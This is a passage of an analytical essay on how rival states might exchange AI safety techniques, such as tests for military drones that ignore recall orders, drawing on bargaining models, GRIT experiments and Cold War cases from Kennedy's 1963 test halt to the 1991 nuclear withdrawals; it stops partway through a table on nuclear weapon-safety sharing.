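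Kydd's argument favors a large first step, because it would take about seven units to make imitation unprofitable. But if the rival is hostile and sends nothing back, a peaceful state that opens with seven units loses about 14, compared with 2 if it opens with one, so Watson's argument favors the smaller step.

The second step makes imitation attractive, so a peaceful state can get some of the benefits of both by starting with one unit and raising the stakes slowly. With these numbers, a hostile state gains nothing by imitating as long as each step is no more than 48 percent larger than the last. Its reply to even a one-unit step is then informative. Increasing the steps this slowly takes time, since the fifth would still be smaller than five units, and a crisis may interrupt the exchange before it reaches anything useful. The steps also eventually have to shrink as the remaining stock runs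 down.

The compromise depends on a hostile state losing more from a disclosure than a peaceful one does. If both lost 2, any increase in the size of the steps would lead hostile states to imitate peaceful ones. A government should therefore ask whether a disclosure would hurt a hostile sender more than a peaceful one, as well as how much the sender would lose overall. Political damage at home is a poor substitute unless it too would be greater for a hostile government. A leader criticized for sharing anything with a rival has made a sacrifice, but an ambitious leader might accept the same criticism for a large military gain.

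Stakes can also rise for reasons that have little to do with trust. Chisik (1998) modeled trade agreements in which countries specialize and invest in serving a particular partner. Each country then loses more by breaking the agreement, so it can credibly promise lower tariffs than it could at the start. Likewise, a ministry that has built its drone testing around a rival's software and regular updates would lose more by cheating than it would have in the first month. But it is doubtful that a ministry would let itself become so dependent on a rival.

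### Rivals who need each other's next idea

In all the examples above, each side starts with a stock of knowledge and gradually hands it over. The economist Jeremy Stein asked in 2008 why competing firms share ideas they are still developing. In his model, firm A has an idea and can tell firm B. If it does, B has a probability *p* of thinking of an improvement, which it can tell A, and so on until one of them runs out of ideas. Neither can improve on an idea it hasn't heard. Each new idea is worth a fraction *β* of the previous one, and the firms compete for a share *θ* of their customers.

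When A shares an idea with B, it gives up its lead among the customers they compete for, but it may get an improvement back. Stein showed that the firms will keep talking honestly if *p* × *β* is at least *θ*. With *p* at 0.5 and *β* at 0.95, they can share as long as they compete for less than about half of their customers. The condition stays the same throughout the conversation because the value of continuing and the temptation to stop fall together. The conversation cannot unravel from the last step because nobody knows which idea will be the last.

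Military rivals might have a similar conversation if A sent B a test for drones that ignore recall orders, and B used it to find a new kind of failure and sent back a better test. But *θ* is presumably high for two states that think they might fight each other. If *θ* were 0.6, the chance of a useful reply would have to be above 63 percent. If they competed over everything, no chance would be high enough, because *p* and *β* are both below 1. Much of what they know about weapons is probably subject to that kind of total competition, but knowledge about preventing accidental launches may not be. The side that knows less may also be unable to improve on what it hears, so the other would have little reason to continue.

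Stein's model also reveals a weakness in the worked example, where each side notices at once if the other withholds. In his model, a firm can pass on a worthless idea, and its competitor won't discover this until the conversation is over. If both firms could think of new ideas without each other's help, a firm would always do better by lying, however long the conversation lasted. They stay honest because each needs the other's next idea, and a competitor who receives nonsense cannot improve on it. Two states that exchange finished techniques don't have this protection, so they need a way to recognize a sham disclosure before they send the next technique.

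The model also bears on whether a recipient will pass ideas on. Stein extended it to a line of firms, each competing with its neighbors. In one example, a firm shares what it has learned with the next firm if the first conversation produced six or fewer ideas, but not if it produced seven or more, because the firm would then be giving away too much in return for one further improvement. This might reassure a sender that fears valuable techniques will spread to the recipient's competitors, but it gives no reason to expect the recipient to withhold them from its allies.

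### Remedies for free-riding

The worked example assumed simultaneous release, which removes the advantage of going second. Lockwood and Thomas found that two players never do better by alternating than they could by moving together, though the difference almost disappears if they are very patient. This is moderately reassuring for Osgood's method, which requires one side to go first. Simultaneous release is also harder than it sounds, because one side's file may arrive empty. Encrypting the files first doesn't help, because exchanging the keys raises the same problem.

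A trusted third party can hold both disclosures until each side has delivered. Admati and Perry found that a comparable arrangement, the subscription game, produces an efficient outcome in their model. Partners pledge contributions but pay only if the pledges cover the whole cost. For safety knowledge, a neutral country's institute could collect a test procedure from each state, try both on its own system, and release them only if both worked. This would deal with sham disclosures as well as empty files. But the institute would need considerable expertise, and both states would have to trust it with material they hesitate to show each other. It would also learn everything they exchanged, so the arrangement is more plausible for tests of general AI systems than for anything specific to weapons.

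A third party can ensure that both sides deliver, but it cannot easily make them adopt what they receive. Schelling considered bargains in which one side cannot observe whether the other complies, and suggested tying them to something it can observe, as when a firm pays a salesman by his sales instead of his effort. A could make its next step depend on B holding a certain number of drone tests in front of A's engineers. B might then hold the tests but ignore the results, so the visible measure has to be close to what A cares about.

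States can also put up collateral. Schelling mentions the old practice of exchanging hostages, and a modern equivalent might be a sum of money that a third party holds and a cheat forfeits. The sum only has to exceed what a state would gain by cheating on one step, minus what it would lose in later steps, so it need not match the value of the whole exchange. Governments may find it humiliating to post a bond that a rival would collect, and they could still disagree about whether a late or incomplete disclosure counts as cheating.

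Such disagreements are a reason not to end the exchange after a single failure, which is what both states do in the worked example. Schelling observed that a donor's threat to cut off all foreign aid is hard to believe, because carrying it out would hurt both sides so much. He thought a small reduction for each small misuse would be more convincing. A state could disclose less when its rival's last disclosure was late or thin, then return to the full amount once the rival made up the difference. But this milder penalty deters less, so a state that uses it should start with a smaller step than the worked example allows.

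## What laboratory experiments found

The bargaining models assume that each side works out which move benefits it most. Osgood's method also depends on psychology, because he expected people who distrust an opponent to respond to small, announced concessions anyway. Psychologists began testing this in the late 1960s, mostly with students playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma for points or small sums. In most of these tests, participants believed they were playing against another person, but the opponent's moves followed a script. Everyone in a given condition therefore faced the same strategy, but only one side was making real decisions.

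### GRIT against tit for tat

Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds against one of four scripted opponents. The GRIT opponent stated its general intentions, announced its specific choices and retaliated to some extent when the participant exploited it. The others were a competitor that made deceitful announcements, a silent tit-for-tat player and a player that cooperated half the time. Both groups and individuals cooperated more with the GRIT opponent than with the others. In the last ten rounds, all four opponents cooperated every time without announcing it, and the difference disappeared toward the end of those rounds.

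If the experimenters divided the participants evenly, only eight groups and eight individuals faced each opponent. The comparison with tit for tat was also somewhat unfair, because only the GRIT opponent could explain itself. Participants may have responded to the explanation more than to the pattern of moves.

Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, first classified 87 participants as cooperators or competitors. Their opponent cooperated half the time for ten rounds, then switched to GRIT, tit for tat or constant cooperation for the next ten. Both kinds of participant responded cooperatively only to GRIT. This is encouraging for rivals, because the competitors had a less favorable view of people than the cooperators did, seeing them as more competitive and less truthful. The weak response to constant cooperation suggests that generosity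 alone does not explain GRIT's success. If a state sends one technique after another without explaining why or reacting when it gets nothing back, its rival may simply accept them.

In *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, Betz (1991) made a fairer comparison by varying strategy and communication separately. Eighty participants, half of them women, played a game described to them as an arms race, with six levels of cooperation. GRIT drew more cooperation than tit for tat, and GRIT with communication drew the most. But participants also exploited the GRIT opponent more often, which matters a great deal when the sender cannot take back a concession.

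A strategy can draw more cooperation from a rival and still leave the sender worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states have 20 opportunities to disclose. As in the earlier payoff table, each disclosure lowers the sender's payoff by 2 and raises the recipient's by 3. Under tit for tat, each state discloses ten times, so A gains 30 and loses 20, for a total of 10. Under GRIT, A discloses 19 times and B discloses 14 times, so A gains 42 and loses 38, for a total of 4.

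The ranking changes if A is confident that B will use what it receives. With the 90 percent chance of adoption from the earlier example, A's net loss per disclosure falls to 0.65, and A's total is about 30 under GRIT and 24 under tit for tat. A government therefore cannot choose a strategy knowing only how often the other player cooperated in laboratory experiments. It also needs to know how much it would lose from an unanswered disclosure.

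### Which parts of the method mattered

Osgood's method combined several kinds of behavior, and a few experiments tried to separate them. In one, participants received either one of two handwritten notes from their opponent after the tenth round or no note. In the first note, the opponent wrote, "If you cooperate, I will." In the second, which followed Osgood's advice, the opponent promised to cooperate unconditionally, because this was how both players could earn the most points. Both notes increased cooperation, but the unconditional one increased it more, especially in the last ten rounds, when the opponent always cooperated and was easiest to exploit.

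This supports Osgood's view that a government should invite a response without demanding one. In an exchange of safety knowledge, A might tell B, "We are sending this test because accidents with drones endanger us both," without demanding a test in return. But the participant in the experiment could check the reason in the note against the payoff table, while B would have to judge for itself whether A's stated reason was the real one.

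Announcements also need to be true. In the experiment by Lindskold and Collins, the deceitful competitor also talked to participants but drew less cooperation than GRIT. Betz found that explicit communication made participants less likely to deceive the GRIT opponent, so honest announcements may give the sender some protection as well as encourage a response.

The evidence on retaliation is less clear. In one experiment, participants could penalize their opponent. The opponent then retaliated by various amounts or not at all, before sending a series of honest promises to cooperate. Participants who had received a penalty equal to their own were at first more cooperative than those who had received a five-point or 20-point penalty. This advantage faded, presumably because the opponent did nothing when participants exploited its later promises. An opponent that had not retaliated was not significantly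 less effective than one that had retaliated equally.

A proportionate response may therefore help start cooperation without being enough to maintain it. An experiment with 120 participants found no advantage in adding tit for tat to GRIT, even though GRIT alone is open to exploitation. These results give little reason to think that a government must withhold its next disclosure after every missed reply, but they do not show how many missed replies it can safely ignore.

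Most of these games are what Lawler (1992), in *Power Processes in Bargaining*, calls tacit bargaining, where the parties maneuver toward an unstated agreement. In explicit bargaining, they acknowledge that they are negotiating and exchange offers directly. Boyle and Lawler tested Osgood's ideas in explicit bargaining in *Resolving Conflict through Explicit Bargaining* (1991). Their participants exchanged offers on an issue over several rounds and could punish each other. Unilateral initiatives led to more concessions and less hostility than a reciprocity strategy. Tit-for-tat retaliation against punishment increased hostility at first but reduced it over time.

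That pattern is awkward for a government because the bad effects of retaliation come first. If A delays a disclosure after B fails to send one, B may respond angrily for several months before becoming more cooperative. Officials who judge the policy after the first month would probably conclude it had failed.

The effects of consistency and persistence are harder to isolate because the scripted GRIT opponents usually combined all the elements of the strategy. In 1978, Lindskold compared the existing research with each of Osgood's recommendations and considered it broadly supportive. Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed experiments, computer simulations and studies of relations between nations. He concluded that general reciprocity usually works when a side also uses unilateral initiatives to escape mutual competition. This supports a more limited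 use of initiatives than Osgood proposed, in which a government would mostly reciprocate and would take an unrequested step when both sides were stuck.

### Raising the stakes

Economists have tested whether relationships work better when the stakes start low. Andreoni and Samuelson, in *Building Rational Cooperation* (2006), had pairs play the prisoner's dilemma twice, keeping the total money at stake constant but varying how it was split between the two games. If both players cared only about money and knew this about each other, they would defect in both games regardless of the split. In practice, many players cooperated, and pairs did best when the second game was worth more than the first.

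This fits the theory of starting small. It also weakens the argument that an exchange must unravel if its last step is known, since people often cooperate when they expect their partner to. In a later experiment, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson let the players choose the stakes themselves, and the players learned with experience to start small.

Ye, Zheng, Nikolov and Asher studied a coordination problem in *One Step at a Time* (2020). Participants played many rounds in groups, and a group succeeded in a round only if every member contributed. Some groups faced high stakes from the beginning. Others started with low stakes and moved to the high level either in one jump or gradually. The gradual groups coordinated most successfully once the stakes were high.

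The groups that jumped to high stakes had also started small, so low initial stakes were not enough by themselves. If two states spend a year exchanging definitions of AI incidents and then propose to exchange training methods for military drones, that year may tell each state little about how the other will behave when much more is at stake. Intermediate steps, such as sharing test methods for civilian systems, would let them update their expectations as they went.

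The two experiments cover both games that rivals might be playing, and both support rising stakes. Their results are consistent with the earlier model of shrinking disclosures, because participants were uncertain about their partners and because the experimenter could make the next round as valuable as the design required, while a state cannot always find a more valuable disclosure to make next.

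A player who loses a round of the prisoner's dilemma usually starts the next with the same options and payoffs, whereas a rival that discloses knowledge cannot take it back. The experiments therefore probably make high-stakes steps seem safer than they would be in an exchange of knowledge.

### Competitors who share information

The experiment closest to an exchange of safety knowledge is Ganglmair, Holcomb and Myung's *Expectations of Reciprocity When Competitors Share Information* (2020). It used a centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing to continue or stop. Continuing meant sharing information with a competitor, which could benefit both players later but let the competitor stop and keep the advantage.

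A player in this position has reason to doubt that sharing will benefit it, because the competitor may have nothing useful to send back or may decide to keep what it has. In the experiment, beliefs about the competitor's intentions mattered more than its ability to reciprocate. In terms of Stein's model of conversations between firms, players worried more about whether a competitor would share an improvement than about whether it would think of one.

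This is moderately good news for states with unequal knowledge. If state A knows more than state B about controlling military AI, B may only occasionally have something new to offer. A might keep sharing anyway if it believed that B would share whatever B found. B could strengthen that belief by promptly sending even a minor improvement to one of A's tests, along with a record of how B found the fault in the test.

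The experimenters set the value of the information, so a player could not pass off a useless idea as a valuable one. Governments would have to assess each technique themselves. The players also competed for money, whereas a military rival might use the information to kill the sender's soldiers. Such a rival could reciprocate faithfully and still prepare for war, so its good faith in the exchange would not remove this danger.

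### What the public thinks of an unequal reply

Officials also have to consider opinion at home. Survey experiments in April and May 2023 tested public reactions among 1,913 Americans and 1,601 Chinese, using a hypothetical trade war set in 2025. Participants read that one country had removed tariffs on $100 billion of the other's goods. The other country then did the same for $150 billion, $100 billion or $50 billion of goods, or refused to change its policy. Participants said whether they approved of how their own country had handled the situation.

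The table shows the percentage who approved.

| Value of the reply | Americans, US moved first | Americans, US replied | Chinese, China moved first | Chinese, China replied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | 77 | 67 | 76 | 79 |
| $100 billion | 79 | 72 | 76 | 77 |
| $50 billion | 63 | 69 | 67 | 84 |
| None | 60 | 45 | 63 | 70 |

When their own country moved first, people did not approve more if the country received more than it gave, but they clearly disliked receiving less. American approval was 16 percentage points lower when China replied with half the amount instead of the full amount, and Chinese approval was nine points lower when the United States did the same to China. Approval after a half-sized reply was not significantly higher than after no reply.

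People judged a half-sized reply much less harshly when their own government made it. In both countries, such a reply was then about as popular as an equal one and much more popular than refusing. In an exchange, B's government may therefore satisfy its public by returning half of what it received, while A's public sees that reply as hardly better than nothing. If B knows less and cannot easily send something of equal value, A's government may need to explain in advance why a smaller reply is acceptable.

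Most respondents still approved of their country's handling of the situation when it made the first concession and got nothing in return. This suggests that one unanswered concession need not be politically disastrous, although the survey did not test repeated ones. It also had no condition in which neither country made a concession, so its results don't show whether moving first raised or lowered support for the government.

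Tariffs are easier for the public to judge than safety knowledge. Participants could compare $50 billion with $100 billion, and they read in the scenario that the trade war was costly to both countries. Few people could compare a drone test with a set of accident records, even if both governments published them. Governments can also restore tariffs, so approval of a tariff cut is weak evidence that the public would accept an irreversible disclosure.

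### From students to states

States make decisions through organizations, and groups often behave differently from individuals. In repeated face-to-face games, two individuals usually cooperate at high rates, while two groups usually compete, even though competition leaves both worse off. Groups tend to distrust each other more than individuals do, and their members can encourage one another to act selfishly. A proposal to share an alignment technique would have to pass through ministries whose staff can reinforce each other's suspicions.

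Lindskold and Collins found that GRIT worked as well with groups as with individuals, which partly answers this concern. But the groups in their experiment believed that their opponent was an individual, and distrust is likely to be greater between groups. The participants also did not have to answer to legislatures, armed forces and companies with different interests in the result.

In most of the games, players could also see whether the other side had cooperated. Some experiments obscured this with noise, meaning random errors that change the effect of a player's move. There, a strategy that returned slightly more than it had received drew more cooperation than strict tit for tat. Suppose A and B each normally send five useful test cases a month, but an error reduces B's contribution to four. Under tit for tat, the shortfall would keep passing between them. If A instead sends one more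 than it received, it sends five and the exchange recovers.

This supports some generosity when a reply is late or incomplete. It helps less with adoption, which A may not be able to observe at all. A rival that knows its partner tolerates errors can also withhold information deliberately and call it a mistake.

Pilisuk (1984), in *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, used a game closer to this problem. Before the move that determined their payoffs, players could ask to inspect the other side's armaments, and the other side could refuse. They could also launch a surprise attack. Pilisuk treated inspection partly as a way to communicate intentions, since asking for one can express doubt and refusing can create it. But with military AI, B might refuse because it has abandoned A's technique or because an inspection would expose weaknesses in its drones, and A could not easily tell which.

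Most of the experiments also gave both sides the same payoffs. Lawler argues, from research on bargaining and mutual threats, that unequal power leads to more hostile tactics and fewer conciliatory ones. He defines power as the harm one party can do to another, including by depriving it of something it needs. On this view, two states that each depend on the other's safety knowledge should bargain more constructively than a pair in which one knows a great deal and the other has little to offer.

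Experiments with scripted opponents also leave out the difficulty of continuing to make concessions after being exploited. Scripted opponents can announce a concession, carry it out and continue after the participant exploits them, because the experimenter has already decided that they will. A government would have to decide again whether to continue after each disappointing reply, while its own officials argued about whether the last disclosure had been a mistake.

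## When states made the first move without an agreement

Kennedy in 1963, Gorbachev in 1985 and George H. W. Bush in 1991 each announced a concession on nuclear weapons before the other superpower had promised anything. The Soviet Union responded to Kennedy and Bush within weeks. Gorbachev kept his concession in place for about 19 months, but the United States never matched it.

### Kennedy's test halt of 1963

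In a speech on June 10, 1963, President Kennedy called for better relations with the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. About ten days later the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and by late July they had completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which still allowed underground tests. Over the following months, as Russia Matters recounts, each side announced cuts in military spending and in its production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in warheads. Each also pulled some troops back from the front lines in Central Europe. The two governments did not negotiate these steps in detail.

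In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued that the Soviet replies were proportionate to the American proposals, at least at first. Much of what Kennedy did fits Osgood's rules. He declared a general policy, announced the step publicly, and kept the American deterrent, since weapons laboratories could go on testing underground. It is unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Bidgood notes that Kennedy's papers list a copy of Osgood's 1962 book, sent by someone in Ann Arbor, but this does not show that he read it.

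Each side could check the test halt without the other's help, because an atmospheric explosion leaves radioactive debris that other countries can detect. The cuts in spending and fissile material were harder to observe, so each government relied more on what the other announced.

The main rival explanation is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. According to The Nation's *JFK's Presidential Courage*, Kennedy knew how close he had come to losing control of events and wanted to avoid a repeat. Freeman adds that the crisis frightened the public in both countries, and that both governments saw Mao's China as a possible common threat. In the same speech, Kennedy announced that the two sides and Britain had already agreed to test-ban talks in Moscow. Both governments therefore probably wanted a treaty before he made his concession, so the concession may have affected the timing more than the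 result.

The exchange slowed by autumn. Etzioni attributed this to concern in Washington that hopes were too high, objections from allies, especially West Germany, and the approaching election. Matthew Bunn, writing for the Belfer Center, points out that Etzioni overlooked further initiatives under President Johnson. Even a successful series of steps can draw objections from a government's own allies, who may ask why it is giving a rival anything.

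### The Soviet test moratorium of 1985 to 1987

On July 28, 1985, less than five months after becoming the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to President Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests on August 6. He announced the halt publicly on July 29. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) reconstructs the episode largely from declassified records. The table combines its account with newspaper reports from the time.

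| Date | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| July 1985 | Announces a halt until January 1, 1986 | Invites Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada |
| January 1986 | Extends the halt by three months and proposes abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000 | Replies in February to only the first part of the proposal |
| March 1986 | Promises to continue until the next American test | Tests on March 22 and offers to demonstrate a new way of measuring explosions |
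| May 1986 | Renews the halt | Continues testing |
| August 1986 | Extends the halt to January 1, 1987 | Rejects a moratorium as contrary to its security interests |
| January 1987 | Renews the halt again | Tests in February, after which the halt ends |

Gorbachev followed Osgood's rule on persistence more faithfully than Kennedy or Bush did. But he also asked for a specific reply, an American halt to testing, and repeatedly made his own restraint depend on it. *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, by Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff, reports that the political scientist Alexander George thought this too conditional for a GRIT measure. Gorbachev also enforced the condition inconsistently. In March he said that his halt would last only until the next American test, but he renewed it in May even though American testing had continued. Washington could reasonably conclude that it would lose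 little by continuing to test.

The Reagan administration had several reasons to refuse. The United States had been modernizing its nuclear forces since 1981 and had new weapons to test, while the Soviet program had slowed. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a mutual halt would prevent the United States from catching up. Some officials suspected that Gorbachev wanted to block the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile defense, and a 1986 Soviet document gives this some support. In an official statement from December 1985, the administration maintained that the United States would need to test as long as it relied on nuclear weapons to deter an attack (Reagan Library, 1985).

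If the administration meant this, the two sides were not in a prisoner's dilemma. In terms of the earlier payoff table, the American loss from a halt (*k*) was greater than *b* + *m*, so Washington preferred testing by both sides to a halt by both. Reassurance about Soviet motives could not have changed that preference. A state considering a disclosure should therefore ask whether its rival would want a mutual exchange even if the rival trusted it completely.

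The way Gorbachev announced the halt also did some harm, because it led each government to treat the other's offer as publicity. His public statement followed his letter so quickly that American officials took it for a "grandstand call." They hurried to send their invitation to Nevada before he spoke, so that it would look like a counteroffer, and the Soviet news agency TASS dismissed the invitation as a distraction.

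Neither side had much difficulty seeing what the other did. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the Soviet government had counted 24 American tests by December 1986 and said the United States had left four of them unannounced. If that count was right, the Soviets could detect tests that the United States had not announced. Americans could likewise see that Soviet testing had stopped, but they could not tell from this why it had stopped.

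The moratorium may still have had an effect. The two sides exchanged visits to their test sites in January 1988, held a joint verification experiment later that year, and ratified two older treaties limiting nuclear explosions in 1990. *Three-Way Street* (1990), by the political scientists Goldstein and Freeman, credits the moratorium with improving the Soviet Union's image among the American public, American allies and a few officials. But Gorbachev was also replacing senior officials, opening up Soviet politics and making other arms proposals, so it is hard to say how much the moratorium contributed.

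### The withdrawals of 1991

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power. The coup collapsed within days, but it left the Bush administration worried about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. On September 27 Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He said he would do this whether or not the Soviet Union responded, and listed steps he hoped it would take.

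Gorbachev answered on October 5. He promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of tactical missiles, to take 503 long-range missiles off alert, and to stop nuclear testing for a year. Bush announced another round of cuts in January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, followed the next day.

Bush followed Osgood's rule that a government should carry out its step regardless of the reply, but he broke two others by making his first step very large and specifying the response he wanted. He also prepared the other side better than Gorbachev had in 1985. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev in person, and Bush telephoned him before speaking on television. Bidgood and Revill think this personal approach, the good relationship between the two leaders and the size of the cuts probably all contributed, but they cannot separate their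 effects.

Gorbachev had other reasons to say yes. He and Bush had signed a treaty reducing long-range weapons in July, and both countries had largely finished modernizing their forces. The Soviet economy was in crisis, and a Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles. Bush also needed savings, because he faced a growing budget deficit.

The United States gave up little in some of its concessions. The Navy was already interested in removing nuclear Tomahawk missiles from its surface ships, and Bush's national security adviser privately called one of the canceled missiles "a terrible program." A state that wants to get rid of a weapon anyway has little to lose by going first. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what happens when an unanswered concession would seriously harm the state that made it.

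Gorbachev's test halt in 1991 was almost the same concession as his earlier one, but this time it prompted a bipartisan bill in Congress. In October 1992 the United States adopted its own moratorium and, according to Bidgood and Revill, has observed it ever since. Between the two halts, the relationship between the countries and the American need for tests had changed much more than the concession had.

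The two governments did not agree on any inspections for the 1991 withdrawals. They relied on each other's announcements and on their own intelligence, which is poorly suited to counting small warheads in storage. American officials later accused Russia of failing to complete some of the withdrawals, which Russia denied. Without an agreed starting count or a right to inspect, neither could prove its case. Two states that promised to use each other's AI test methods would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse because satellites can detect even less about software than about warheads.

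### Measuring reciprocity with event data

Some political scientists have used event data to study how states usually respond to each other, because case histories cannot show this. They search news reports and other public sources for acts by one government toward another, and score each act from hostile to cooperative. The Conflict and Peace Data Bank, one of the best-known collections, covered about 135 countries and drew on more than 70 sources.

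Goldstein and Freeman applied this approach to four decades of relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. They estimated how far each country's behavior depended on its own past behavior and on what the others had just done. A simplified version for two countries, A and B, is:

*A*'s cooperation this month = *g* × *A*'s cooperation last month + *h* × *B*'s cooperation last month

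The number *g* measures routine, the tendency of a bureaucracy to keep doing what it did before, and *h* measures reciprocity. Suppose *g* is 0.5 and *h* is 0.2. If B becomes ten points more cooperative for one month, A becomes two points more cooperative the next month and one point the month after, and then the effect fades. If B stays ten points more cooperative, A eventually settles four points above its old level.

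*U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (Goldstein and Freeman 1991) found that the behavior of all three powers was a fairly stable mix of routine and reciprocity. This supports Osgood's basic assumption that rivals respond to each other. It does not show how often a rival answered a cooperative move in kind, because the method estimates an average response rather than matching each move with a reply. The average also includes hostile answers to hostile acts, so two states could score high on reciprocity just by trading threats.

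Goldstein and Freeman also simulated several strategies, and the most effective was a version of GRIT in which the initiator steadily becomes more cooperative. Schneider and colleagues did not find this surprising. The simplified model above would predict it, because each additional gesture adds to the response. However, the model leaves out what the initiator loses and assumes that the rival will never learn to take concessions for granted.

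Other studies of event data have had mixed results. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* examined 12 pairs of states and found reciprocity in nearly all the pairs in sustained conflict, so reciprocity is not limited to the superpowers. McGinnis and Williams (1989) found that one-sided policy changes did little to alter the American-Soviet rivalry between 1948 and 1978.

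Schneider and colleagues used data from 1948 to 1989 to test three explanations for the Soviet Union's more cooperative behavior toward the United States. They found that Gorbachev's rise to power mattered most and American pressure less. The change of leader made unilateral initiatives possible, but conflict between the two countries offset the initiatives' effect. The method could therefore be credited with what a new leader achieved, although the two are difficult to separate because Gorbachev began making his proposals soon after taking office. Because the study focuses on Soviet behavior, it provides little evidence about whether Soviet concessions changed what Washington did.

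All of these studies are limited as evidence about the exchange of safety knowledge because event data include only what public sources report. If one government privately sent another a test procedure for military drones, the transfer would not appear in the data.

### Concessions that look like weakness or a trick

Critics of unilateral initiatives argue that a hostile government will assume the worst about a concession. It may dismiss it as a trick, or take it as a sign of weakness and wait for more concessions.

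The Reagan administration had a historical reason to suspect a trick. Goodby recounts that the Soviet Union joined an earlier test moratorium in 1958, and that Khrushchev ended it in 1961 with a series of tests that included the largest ever, at more than 50 megatons. Officials who remembered this were determined not to fall for another unverified halt. Soviet officials were often suspicious too. Even in 1991, when relations were good, Gorbachev had to persuade senior officials that Bush's offer was genuine.

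An irreversible step may also fail to convince a suspicious rival. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States then destroyed its stocks and converted its facilities. It invited the Soviet health minister to visit one of them, and he accepted. A senior Russian scholar later said that the Soviet military would not have believed the Americans whatever they did. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own program. This is perhaps the most worrying case for a state that hopes its rival will do what it promises.

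There is also evidence that American officials read concessions as weakness. Alan Collins, who has argued that Gorbachev's policy resembled GRIT, concedes in a response to a critic (Collins 1999, *Reply*) that the Reagan administration seemed intent on pocketing Soviet concessions and believed that its own toughness had produced them. Bush similarly claimed in 1992 that "peace through strength" had worked. Wittner notes that Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders have denied that American military power overawed them.

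The American reading may have been right. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue that scholars had paid too little attention to the Soviet Union's economic incentives to retreat. If economic decline was forcing Gorbachev to make concessions, Washington could expect more of them without giving anything in return. But taking the concessions for granted may have done harm later. Collins thinks a sense of Western betrayal helped Russian hard-liners in the 1990s and contributed to delays in ratifying an arms treaty.

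### How far persistence and cost can help

Defenders of Osgood's method reply that a government can overcome suspicion by persisting and by taking steps that demand more sacrifice than an insincere government would accept, which is the idea behind costly signals. The 1985 moratorium gives this some support, since Collins argued in an earlier article that Soviet persistence despite American resistance did begin to reduce Western distrust. Bidgood and Revill also advise governments that want a response to choose steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse. Americans thought the moratorium met neither condition, because Gorbachev could resume testing at any time and seemed to have little left to test.

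A disclosure meets the second condition because the sender cannot take it back. It meets the first only if the sender gives up something of value. A state that shares a test for a drone it has already retired would give up little, like a state that stops testing after it has finished its tests.

Disclosing something valuable does more to allay a rival's suspicion of a trick than its suspicion of weakness. Suppose A sends B a valuable procedure for making drones obey recall orders. B may believe that A is sincere but desperate, perhaps because A has just had a serious accident. A larger disclosure would then only confirm B's view. To avoid this, A has to show that it could manage without a deal, which is one reason for Osgood's rule that the initiator should keep its defenses. The risk of looking weak is also a reason for the stronger side to move first, because its concession looks less like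 a surrender.

Gorbachev could keep extending the Soviet testing moratorium because he could end it whenever he chose, but he still came under strain. FBIS (1986), an American government analysis, noted his unusual efforts to justify the August extension to the Soviet public and suggested that he might face pressure to resume testing. By December his government was warning that its restraint could not last indefinitely. When he gave up, the Soviet Union had lost some time but could test again. A state that had sent its rival a new technique at each renewal would have given away five techniques, with no way to take them back.

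Large gestures are also more likely to succeed under three conditions listed by Downs and Rocke (1990): the rival probably does not prefer deadlock, it can read the gesture clearly, and its leader takes a long view. Gorbachev's 1985 moratorium arguably did not meet the first two.

### Why the famous cases mislead

People who recommend unilateral initiatives tend to cite the successes of 1963 and 1991, which makes the method look more reliable than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments have made 40 such initiatives and rivals answered ten of them. If historians write about eight of the ten successes but only four of the 30 failures, a reader will find that two-thirds of the known cases succeeded, when only a quarter of all the initiatives did.

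Unilateral initiatives that fail are easy to overlook because nothing follows them. In 2019 Russia declared a moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, the analyst Dmitry Stefanovich counts it among the initiatives that failed mostly for lack of reciprocity, though he thinks it may have slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat.

Governments also choose when to make a concession. Bush acted when relations were already good, and Kennedy acted just after both sides had been badly frightened. Their success is weak evidence of what would happen if a government tried the same thing with a rival that was neither friendly nor frightened. Bidgood and Revill recognize that three American and Soviet cases cannot support general conclusions, and they suggest that a signal of good intentions may work only if there is already a fair amount of trust.

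Whether an initiative appears to have succeeded can also depend on when observers judge it. The Soviet moratorium looked like a failure in February 1987, but by 1990 a sympathetic observer could connect it with two ratified treaties. Given enough time, an observer can credit almost any initiative with some later agreement, so a fair test would set the deadline for a reply in advance. Event data avoid part of this problem because coders record public concessions whether or not anyone answers them. But the data cannot correct for governments that make concessions only when they already expect a good reply.

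## How nuclear rivals shared weapon-safety technology

The United States has offered other nuclear powers knowledge that would make their weapons harder to set off by accident or without orders. This is closer to an exchange of alignment techniques than the decisions by Kennedy, Gorbachev and Bush to give up weapons or tests. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) uses archives and 20 interviews to compare four such cases and explain why the United States shared some of this technology and withheld the rest.

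| Recipient | Period | What the United States shared | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | The idea of a coded lock | Soviet engineers could build their own |
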